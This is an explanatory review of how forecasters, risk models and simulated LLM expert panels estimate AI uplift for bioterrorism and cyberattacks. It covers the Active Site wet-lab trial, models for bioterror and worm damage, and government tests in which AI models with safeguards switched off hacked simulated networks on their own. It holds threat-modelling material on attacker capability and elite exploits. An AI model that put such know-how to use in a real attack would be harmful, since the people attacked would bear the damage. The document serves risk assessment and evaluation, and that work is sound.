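The 12 percent forecast for the internet group was reasonable. If that had been the true rate, there would have been about a 9 percent chance that five or fewer of the 76 people finished. Chance is very unlikely to explain the error in the forecasts for the AI group. Even if the superforecasters' 16 percent had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1 percent.

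There is only weak statistical support for concluding that generalists understand laboratories better than virologists do. The gap between the virologists and everyone else would arise by chance about 6.5 percent of the time in forecasts for the AI group, and about 18 percent of the time in forecasts for the internet group. The evidence for the superforecasters' lead over all the experts combined was weaker still, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.73. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew samples from the same answers, the three groups kept their order in more than 75 percent of the draws. The more fundamental problem is that this was one trial, and its low result favoured anyone inclined to give low numbers.

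The virologists' forecasts also look better when AI's effect is separated from the difficulty of the tasks. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters and 2.25 times for the whole panel. The trial's statistical model estimates the same ratio at 1.3 for the core tasks, with a wide range around it. The forecast figures are only ratios of medians, and the match is partly luck. Still, the virologists seem to have erred mainly in thinking that nearly a third of beginners could do this work without AI.

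Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result, saw each other's forecasts and answered again. They estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

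That is a small change for people who had just been badly surprised, but it fits their other answers, which suggest that they saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. This fivefold increase in beginners' success rate only about doubled their estimate of the risk, from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

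The first round of risk estimates had also varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave at least 200 times that, 1 percent or more. The range was much narrower in the second round. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, and some of the narrowing may be a response to the trial. But some may be conformity, as can happen in a Delphi exercise, and nothing that happened in those three months showed which of the original estimates was closest to the true risk.

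### Too slow on tests, too high on practice

The first panel thought AI would not match top virologists on a test until after 2030, but AI did so almost immediately. The second panel expected AI to help beginners a great deal in the laboratory, but it helped them little or not at all. The panels erred in opposite directions, so a general tendency to underestimate or overestimate AI can't explain both errors.

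Differences between the panels can explain some of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report discussed below, notes that few people know both a field of risk and how AI is developing. A virologist has no special reason to know how quickly AI's test scores rise, so the first error is unsurprising. But superforecasters sat on both panels and made both errors, so the timing may matter more. The second panel answered when AI was already beating virologists on tests, and some of its members may have been determined not to underestimate AI again.

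The results seem to conflict with another explanation that many people gave when the trial came out, which was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that people find hard to put into words. If so, AI should have helped least where the work depends most on hands and eyes. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which needs sterile technique and an eye for whether the cells are healthy. Beginners were also much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected, even without AI. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of planning that a person can do at a computer.

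*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. The success rate for growing cells fits this view. Hands-on skill still mattered, though. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a flask.

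A reanalysis from November 2026 weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation further. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the handwork look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice on this choice, which takes no manual skill. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the handwork could have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

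Models that beat virologists on a test could still give beginners bad advice, partly because experts write the test questions. They include the relevant details and use the right terms, and the model only has to pick out the correct statements from a list. A beginner may leave out an important fact and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse than the 2026 models on poorly written prompts.

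*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its beginners used much the same generation of models on biology problems that needed only a computer. With AI, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. Yet the models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were evidently not getting all the help the models could give. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did most of the written tests, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. AI companies have also run trials in which experts grade written plans.

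The forecasters probably mistook a test score for practical ability, and then misjudged how well beginners would use the help. The participants made a similar mistake. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Like the people without AI, the forecasters were judging its help without having used it in the trial. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the result.

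Test designers are aware of the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new AI model, says that the Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. On a related test about human pathogens, every model in the report scored between 48 and 61 percent, whereas the typical expert scores below 31 percent even on questions from their own field. With models so far ahead, a gain of a few points on such a test is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. These tasks should bring tests closer to practice, but they still do not test beginners.

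### What would 2026 models do?

After learning the result, the forecasters predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models. For 2026, the middle half of the panel answered between 6 and 7.5 percent, close to the 5.2 percent they had just seen.

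The reanalysis suggests that these forecasts may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. In the AI group, 31 of the 77 people used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method. If good advice had corrected these errors, and they had then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate as the people who chose correctly, 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. Since this was one of the two hardest core tasks, the share completing all three might also have roughly doubled, to about 10 percent. The calculation is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably also better at lab work. Even so, it is a reason to put more weight on results above 7.5 percent than the panel did.

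Such trials are affordable but slow. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the results of quicker tests mean. It also warns that a trial can understate what AI makes possible, because for months after a model's release, users get better at using it and other people build tools around it.

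No one has yet run a comparable public trial with trained biologists, who could spot bad advice and ask better questions.

Beginners matter because there are so many of them, but a person with some training may need much less help from AI to become dangerous.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an attack

Even a perfect laboratory trial would not give the probability of an epidemic. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far current biosecurity tests are from such an estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to get from test results to an estimate for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti wrote the report at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and was later a senior author of the Active Site trial.

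The model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = people × share able to make a virus × share able to carry out the rest of the plan × share who try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti makes the calculation for three groups of people and adds the results. For the estimates, Righetti uses case studies of past bioterrorism, which show what attackers tried and where they failed. For events with no precedent, Righetti uses reference classes, which are records of similar events in other fields. Much of the remaining evidence comes from a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists and biosecurity experts.

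The model compares today's risk with the risk after AI passes two thresholds. The first is met if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is met if a panel of experts judges that AI helps people write satisfactory attack plans. The table shows which inputs change.

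| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus: before → after | Would try, per million per year: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| People with a science or engineering degree | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

With these inputs, and a 20 percent chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent. The 90 percent intervals are 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the first estimate and 0.15 to 13 percent for the second. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These estimates assume that nobody adds new safeguards.

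In the last column of the table, Righetti assumes that more people will want to try making a virus when it becomes easier. Without that assumption, the rounded figures would give roughly half the increase in risk. The changes in ability and in attempts also reinforce each other. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only the share of science graduates able to make a virus rose, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the share who try each year rose, to one in a million. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

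Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each reviewer spent about five hours giving a range for every input, then saw the model's resulting estimate and could override it. After seeing a summary of everyone's reasoning, they could revise their estimates. Their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent a year to 0.6 percent, a little below Righetti's figures.

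This agreement is less reassuring because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons. Righetti acknowledges the risk of anchoring and treats the institute's larger survey, whose participants had not seen his numbers, as a complement. That survey's baseline of 0.3 percent is compatible with his 0.15 percent because it covered every way people might cause an epidemic, including ways that involve no lone attacker. The reviewers also disagreed widely with one another, and on some inputs one reviewer's 90 percent interval didn't overlap with another's.

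The reviewers' uncertainty was greater for outcomes further removed from laboratory work. The typical reviewer's range covered about a factor of 10 for the number of people able to carry out an attack, a factor of 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths. Experts in AI and biology can narrow only the first of these ranges by much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also reports that nobody yet knows whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI ability helps with a particular step of an attack. The paper raises this problem for cyberattacks, but it applies to biological attacks too.

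The Active Site trial measured something close to the model's first threshold, and mid-2025 AI fell short of it. The threshold requires a gain of 10 percentage points, and the largest plausible gain in the trial was about 7, on tasks easier than making influenza. Quoting Righetti's 1.0 percent as the risk from mid-2025 AI would therefore be a mistake. Repeating the trial with current AI could show whether the laboratory threshold is any closer, but it would reveal almost nothing about how many people would try, which is a question for terrorism researchers.

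## Security experts' estimates of AI uplift in cyberattacks

Criminals break into computer networks every day, and some already use AI, so security experts who estimate AI uplift can start from a record of past attacks. Biologists mostly lack such a record. But both groups have difficulty inferring harm from a model's test score.

### From test scores to dollars

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing the risks of AI, published a method for this in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define a scenario by the type of attacker, the type of target and the kind of attack. They chose nine, ranging from amateurs who send deceptive emails to powerful states that spy on other governments. For each scenario, they calculate:

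Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack's probability of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. They keep only the steps at which failure would end the attack, and experts estimate the chance of succeeding at each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. A detailed model of one network would have been more realistic, but it would not have represented thousands of others, and experts would have had to estimate far more numbers.

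The baseline is a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Most of the available statistics are a few years old, which helps because they describe attacks from before criminals used AI widely.

The method then connects each factor to one of two tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For one test task at a time, experts suppose that attackers have an AI model without safeguards that can reliably solve that task and every easier one, and they estimate what each factor would then be. After they have done this for several tasks, anyone can look up the estimate of harm that matches a new model's test result without consulting the experts again.

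Rating a model by the hardest task it has solved assumes that this task is a good summary of what the model can do. A model might solve a hard puzzle and fail an easier one. Many attacks also begin by deceiving people, and neither test measures how well AI does this. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but assume that the scores still give some indication of such skills. The method also can't distinguish between two models that both solve the hardest task in a test.

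### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an expert considers criminal groups that attack small companies, first without useful AI and then with a model that can solve a certain test task.

| | Without useful AI | With AI that solves the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
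| Damage per year | $100 million | $346 million |

No factor rises by more than 60 percent, but the damage becomes 3.5 times as large. A government that measured only AI's effect on the probability of success would miss more than half of the increase.

The expert is unsure about every number in the table, and Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain that makes the total. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range the expert gave, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty in the total.

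Suppose the expert's 90% interval for each factor runs from a third of the value in the last column to three times that value. Multiplying the four lowest values gives about $4 million a year, and multiplying the four highest gives $28 billion. Those totals are unlikely, because all four factors would have to be near their lowest or highest values at once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the simulation gives a 90% interval of about $38 million to $3.1 billion. The median is still $346 million, but the mean is about $840 million because a few very large totals raise it. Murray and colleagues report means, so an expert's upper limits can affect the result as much as their best guesses do.

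The same thing happens within a single factor. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which is below the mean if the range extends further above it than below it. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an expert is certain that there are between 50 and 400 attackers and thinks 120 is most likely, the mean is 155.

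To combine several experts, the simulation picks one at random and draws every factor from that person's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing, and another thinks it doubles each of the four factors, which makes the damage 16 times as large. Half of the simulated totals then show no change and half show a 16-fold increase. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, 14 of the 16 combinations would produce a total that neither expert believes.

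### Nine experts and one scenario

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated one of the nine scenarios, in which criminal groups steal and lock a small company's data and demand payment. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, for ten factors with five test tasks each, and give a range and reasons for every one. They followed the IDEA procedure, with an online workshop run by superforecasters between the two rounds of answers. Because this procedure takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used language models in the role of experts to estimate the other eight scenarios.

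The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the test task got harder. Some of this is probably real uncertainty about how much an AI that can solve very hard puzzles would help criminals, but some may arise because probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent. If a step already works 60 percent of the time, AI can make success at most 1.7 times as likely, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold. Two experts with very different views of AI would therefore appear to nearly agree about that step. A test of hacking skill gives little direct information about how many people will turn to crime or how much a victim will lose, which were among the numbers the experts disagreed about most.

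Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. This is a poor substitute for a test of calibration, because an expert who alone knows an important fact may be right to disagree confidently with everyone else. Seed questions would be better. For example, the experts could estimate what percentage of last year's victims paid, and the researchers could check the estimates against an insurer's unpublished records.

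Two of the answers look like mistakes. One expert, asked how far AI would raise a factor, gave a number only a third of the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor, regardless of difficulty. The second expert may have believed that such tasks have nothing to do with that factor, which an interviewer could have checked. With only nine experts, weighted equally, each supplies a ninth of the simulated totals.

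Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and publish them so that other experts can identify any they dispute. That seems the right use for them, because a specialist in ransom payments who thinks one factor is ten times too high can immediately use the model to see how much correcting it would change the result.

### Malware that spreads by itself

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used a simpler model to study a narrower danger, worms that destroy or lock data. (Righetti also built the bioterrorism model.) A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion.

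Both worms used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that hackers leaked in April 2017, and the attacks followed within about two months. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that the main obstacle is obtaining what they call an "elite exploit", code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. The leak is a useful natural experiment, but it doesn't fully support their concern about less skilled attackers. Anyone could download the tools, yet the two major attacks that followed are attributed to North Korea and Russia.

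The Forecasting Research Institute helped survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts answered, followed by 13 superforecasters and four experts in a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026. They read a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' own probabilities, and they had no chance to discuss their answers. They first considered 2026 with no further improvement in AI. They then assumed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards.

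Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways. Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that its members could launch such a worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to. If p₁ to p₅ are the results, then:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

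If every class had a 5 percent chance of attacking, for example, the chance of at least one attack would be 23 percent. The model multiplies this chance by the damage such an attack would do. The other way was to ask people in the first wave directly about the overall risk. The table gives their median answers for 2026. The two baseline probabilities are calculated from the reported increases.

| | No further improvement in AI | AI enables elite exploits |
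|---|---|---|
| Worm attack costing at least $10 billion: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Worm attack costing at least $10 billion: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Total expected damage from worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Total expected damage from worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups thought the AI ability would roughly triple the chance of a very costly attack. NotPetya was the only attack of that size in the 17 years to 2025, a rate of about 6 percent a year. The superforecasters' baseline is close to that rate, and the experts' is about twice as high.

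According to the risk model, the AI ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The direct answers about probability fit this fairly well. Combined with Halstead and Righetti's range for the damage, the experts' answers imply an increase of about $6 billion and the superforecasters' answers about $2 billion. The risk model also uses Halstead and Righetti's damage figures, so only the probabilities are an independent check.

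The direct estimates of total damage are much higher, with increases of $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters. These totals include smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti doubt that such attacks could explain the gap. They find even the baseline totals implausible, since the historical average is on the order of $1 billion a year. The format of the question may have contributed to the high totals. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the median expert gave 0.095 percent to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds about $1 billion a year to the expected damage if the bottom of the range is used, and $5 billion if the midpoint is used. A respondent who can't tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 could easily change the total by billions of dollars.

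The 41 percent figure comes from at most eight experts, whom the authors chose partly because they were easy to reach. The condition may also have distorted their estimates, as a similar one seems to have done for the biologists who imagined AI matching top virologists. Respondents in the summer of 2025 had to suppose that AI would have, by the end of the year, an ability that most of them thought was years away.

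### Forecasts that were too slow

The median expert expected AI to reach this threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. (A later chapter of the study gives 2032 and 2030.) In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts with the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts now appear too late.

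Halstead and Righetti don't conclude that AI has reached the threshold. None of the exploits Anthropic described met all their criteria for an elite exploit. Anthropic's own specialists also produced those exploits with very large computing budgets, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled hackers. A proper test would need something like the Active Site trial, with hackers instead of novice biologists. But they think it is hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would pass if anyone could download it without safeguards.

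The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since measured a different ability, attacking a whole company network without human help. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete such an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

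Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). So people who test these models for a living also underestimated how fast the models would improve.

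The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent. But the test covered only one network, the model's safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also doesn't show how many hackers could develop an elite exploit with AI's help, so it can't settle whether AI has reached Halstead and Righetti's threshold. In SaferAI's formula, it helps estimate the probability of success against a well-secured but unmonitored network, but it provides almost no evidence about the other three factors.

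### What the evidence can check

Tests like this still give cybersecurity a great advantage over biology. The institute can run every new model on the same network within days, whereas the Active Site trial took more than a year. Forecasts of what AI can do to a computer network can therefore be scored quickly, and experts can learn from their mistakes before the subject changes.

Security experts have many real attacks to study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes an analysis by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI. It also points out that researchers can check a risk model against later losses. If the model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and reported losses hardly change, somebody should review the model. Researchers can't check a bioterrorism model this way, because almost any estimate would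 predict a year without an attack.

Public records of cyberattacks are better for counting attacks than for estimating their cost. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms that puts the damage from one, MyDoom, at $67 billion. They think this figure is far too high, because the list gives no method for its figures and some of the original sources had reasons to exaggerate. Failed attacks are mostly missing from public records because criminals rarely publicise them and companies may never notice them, but nobody can calculate a success rate without counting them. There is nearly as little data on the very worst attacks as there is in biology, with two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost $1 billion or more.

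Attackers' willingness is even harder to measure. Before 2005, individual hackers often released worms that infected large numbers of computers, which suggests that many people would do so again if AI made it easy. But the criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because they feared prosecution. The survey's respondents disagreed strongly about how willing states would be, and no test of an AI model can settle that. Criminologists and intelligence analysts would probably be more useful on this question than exploit writers.

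The damage from an attack can depend on luck. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that either worm could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes to its code. A software expert can say how far a worm might spread, but it takes an economist to estimate what a week without computers would cost a shipping company and its customers.

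Defenders will also respond, using the same AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which three specialists wrote with advice from others, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. AI can shorten most of an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits. Much of a defender's work is slower to change, because several teams must coordinate to install a repair across a large organisation without breaking anything. In the longer term, defenders could use AI to check and repair their systems continuously, with knowledge of their own networks that attackers don't have.

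This reasoning is persuasive, but the consultation gives no probabilities and doesn't say how long the "near term" lasts. It was not meant to reach formal findings or recommendations, and it warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities or track how they change. American national security specialists raised a similar concern in a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey of 111 respondents found that the US government can't verify what AI companies say about their models.

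Halstead and Righetti make the same argument more specifically. They expect the risk of worms to rise between two weeks and three months after the release of a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws, because many users will not yet have installed the patches. Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions that AI has already checked. The survey also asked about giving selected defenders the model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months was enough. An organiser could make part of that dispute checkable by asking respondents to forecast what percentage of computers running a widely used program will have a critical patch installed 30 days after its release.

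## Language models as members of expert panels

Murray and colleagues asked human experts about only one of their nine cyberattack scenarios and used language models in place of experts for the other eight. The main attraction of using models is speed. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert, had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, AI could handle tasks 80 percent longer at the end of a four-month Delphi than at the start.

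### A Delphi in eleven minutes

Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in the Delphi procedure except the person who writes the question:

1. The organiser describes the quantity and supplies the evidence, such as how often an attack succeeds without AI.
2. A program gives five copies of a language model different roles: a defender of company networks, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
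3. Each copy separately gives an estimate and its reasons.
4. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarises the range of answers and the arguments for higher and lower values, without saying which role gave them.
5. The five copies read the summary and answer again, and the program averages their final answers.

Lorenz and Fritz used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. An organiser can also put each question to a fresh copy of the model, so that one answer doesn't anchor the next. Human experts remember their earlier answers, which exposes them to anchoring but also helps them stay consistent.

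### Predicting known scores

Nobody knows how much AI will add to ransomware, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They used published scores from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit 1,507 known software flaws. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The table shows the correlation between the estimates and the true scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

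| Test | Anonymous scores only | Agents and test described |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | around zero or negative | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| BountyBench | about 0.82 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| CyberGym | 0.5 to 0.7 | above 0.94 |

The panels' estimates improved with more evidence. Fifteen anonymous Cybench scores are almost no help in predicting the sixteenth, but once the panels knew which agent's score was missing, their average error was less than 5 percentage points. Estimates for BountyBench had less room to improve because it reports three scores for each agent, and two of them help to predict the third.

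But this kind of estimate is fairly easy. One simulated expert put an agent at around 30 percent because it seemed weaker than one that had scored 60 percent and stronger than one that had scored 22.5 percent. An expert estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware has no similar known values to compare against. On Cybench and CyberGym, the panels were also compared only with a very weak baseline, the average score of the remaining agents. Leaving out a high scorer lowers that average, so the baseline's correlation with the hidden scores is always −1. A forecast based on each agent's release date would have been a stronger baseline.

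The models could also have done well by memorizing the answers, a particular worry with Cybench because it came out before either model's training data ended. But memorization probably explains little of the panels' success. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the scores without any other information, the models' answers were off by 13 to 19 points on average. For agents whose results appeared after the training data ended, the panels' error was only slightly higher than for all agents, at 5.3 points instead of 4.5 for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 instead of 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

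### Agreement with people

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used Cybench tasks to estimate how likely an attack would be to succeed with AI's help. Two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, which Lorenz and Fritz present as encouraging because the human panels were further from each other. But GPT-5.1 must then have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points. At least one of the human panels must also have been quite inaccurate, and it is not known which.

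A model's agreement with human experts would be weak evidence of its accuracy even if the experts all agreed with one another, because models learn from the same reports and articles as people and can pick up the same mistakes. The people who forecast the Active Site trial overestimated the success of beginners with AI by a factor of five, and a simulated panel that matched them perfectly would have made the same error.

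In the ransomware study, both simulated panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on quantities. These are the median estimates for criminals whose AI can solve the hardest test task:

| | Without useful AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Both models' explanations listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but one model's estimate of the number of groups was more than six times the other's. An organiser who read only the explanations would not have noticed the disagreement.

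One question was also ambiguous. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to ask about the second figure, and the human experts read it that way, but four of the five roles on each simulated panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The only Opus role to read the question correctly answered $575,000, learned from the mediator that one estimate was "notably higher", and cut its answer to $275,000. The same can happen in a human Delphi. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every role started within 6 percent of $550,000.

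The last comparison was with a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models gave about 65. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was close to it. The study was published years before the models' training data ended, so it may have been in that data, but the models evidently did not just repeat its answers.

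Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 a few years of newer measurements, which showed ice loss very close to its earlier trend. The model's median forecast for 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A human panel would have needed months to reconvene. Still, it is hard to see why so little new information should lower the forecast by a fifth, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the change was the right size.

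### Lower estimates and narrower ranges

SaferAI's simulated experts all ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. The risk model multiplies these estimates together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

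The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. As the AI in the question became more capable, the human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes, but the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

Narrow ranges can distort the estimate of damage as well as the uncertainty. With SaferAI's formula, a most likely value of 120 attackers and a range from 50 to 400 give a mean of 155. If a simulated expert keeps 120 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 100 and 140, the mean falls to 120 and the expected damage drops by 23 percent. Murray and colleagues think this partly explains why, in two scenarios without a human panel, the model's estimate of damage was lower with 2025 AI than without any AI. The simulated experts had also argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down.

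The simulated experts sometimes gave inconsistent answers, predicting less uplift from AI that could solve a harder task than from AI that could solve an easier one, even though the instructions stated that the first AI could solve both. Human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have helped them avoid this.

### Five roles played by one model

Copies of a model assigned different expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, still have the same training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. In SaferAI's case, a language model also wrote the descriptions of the experts, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

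In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same role played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In the pilot study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

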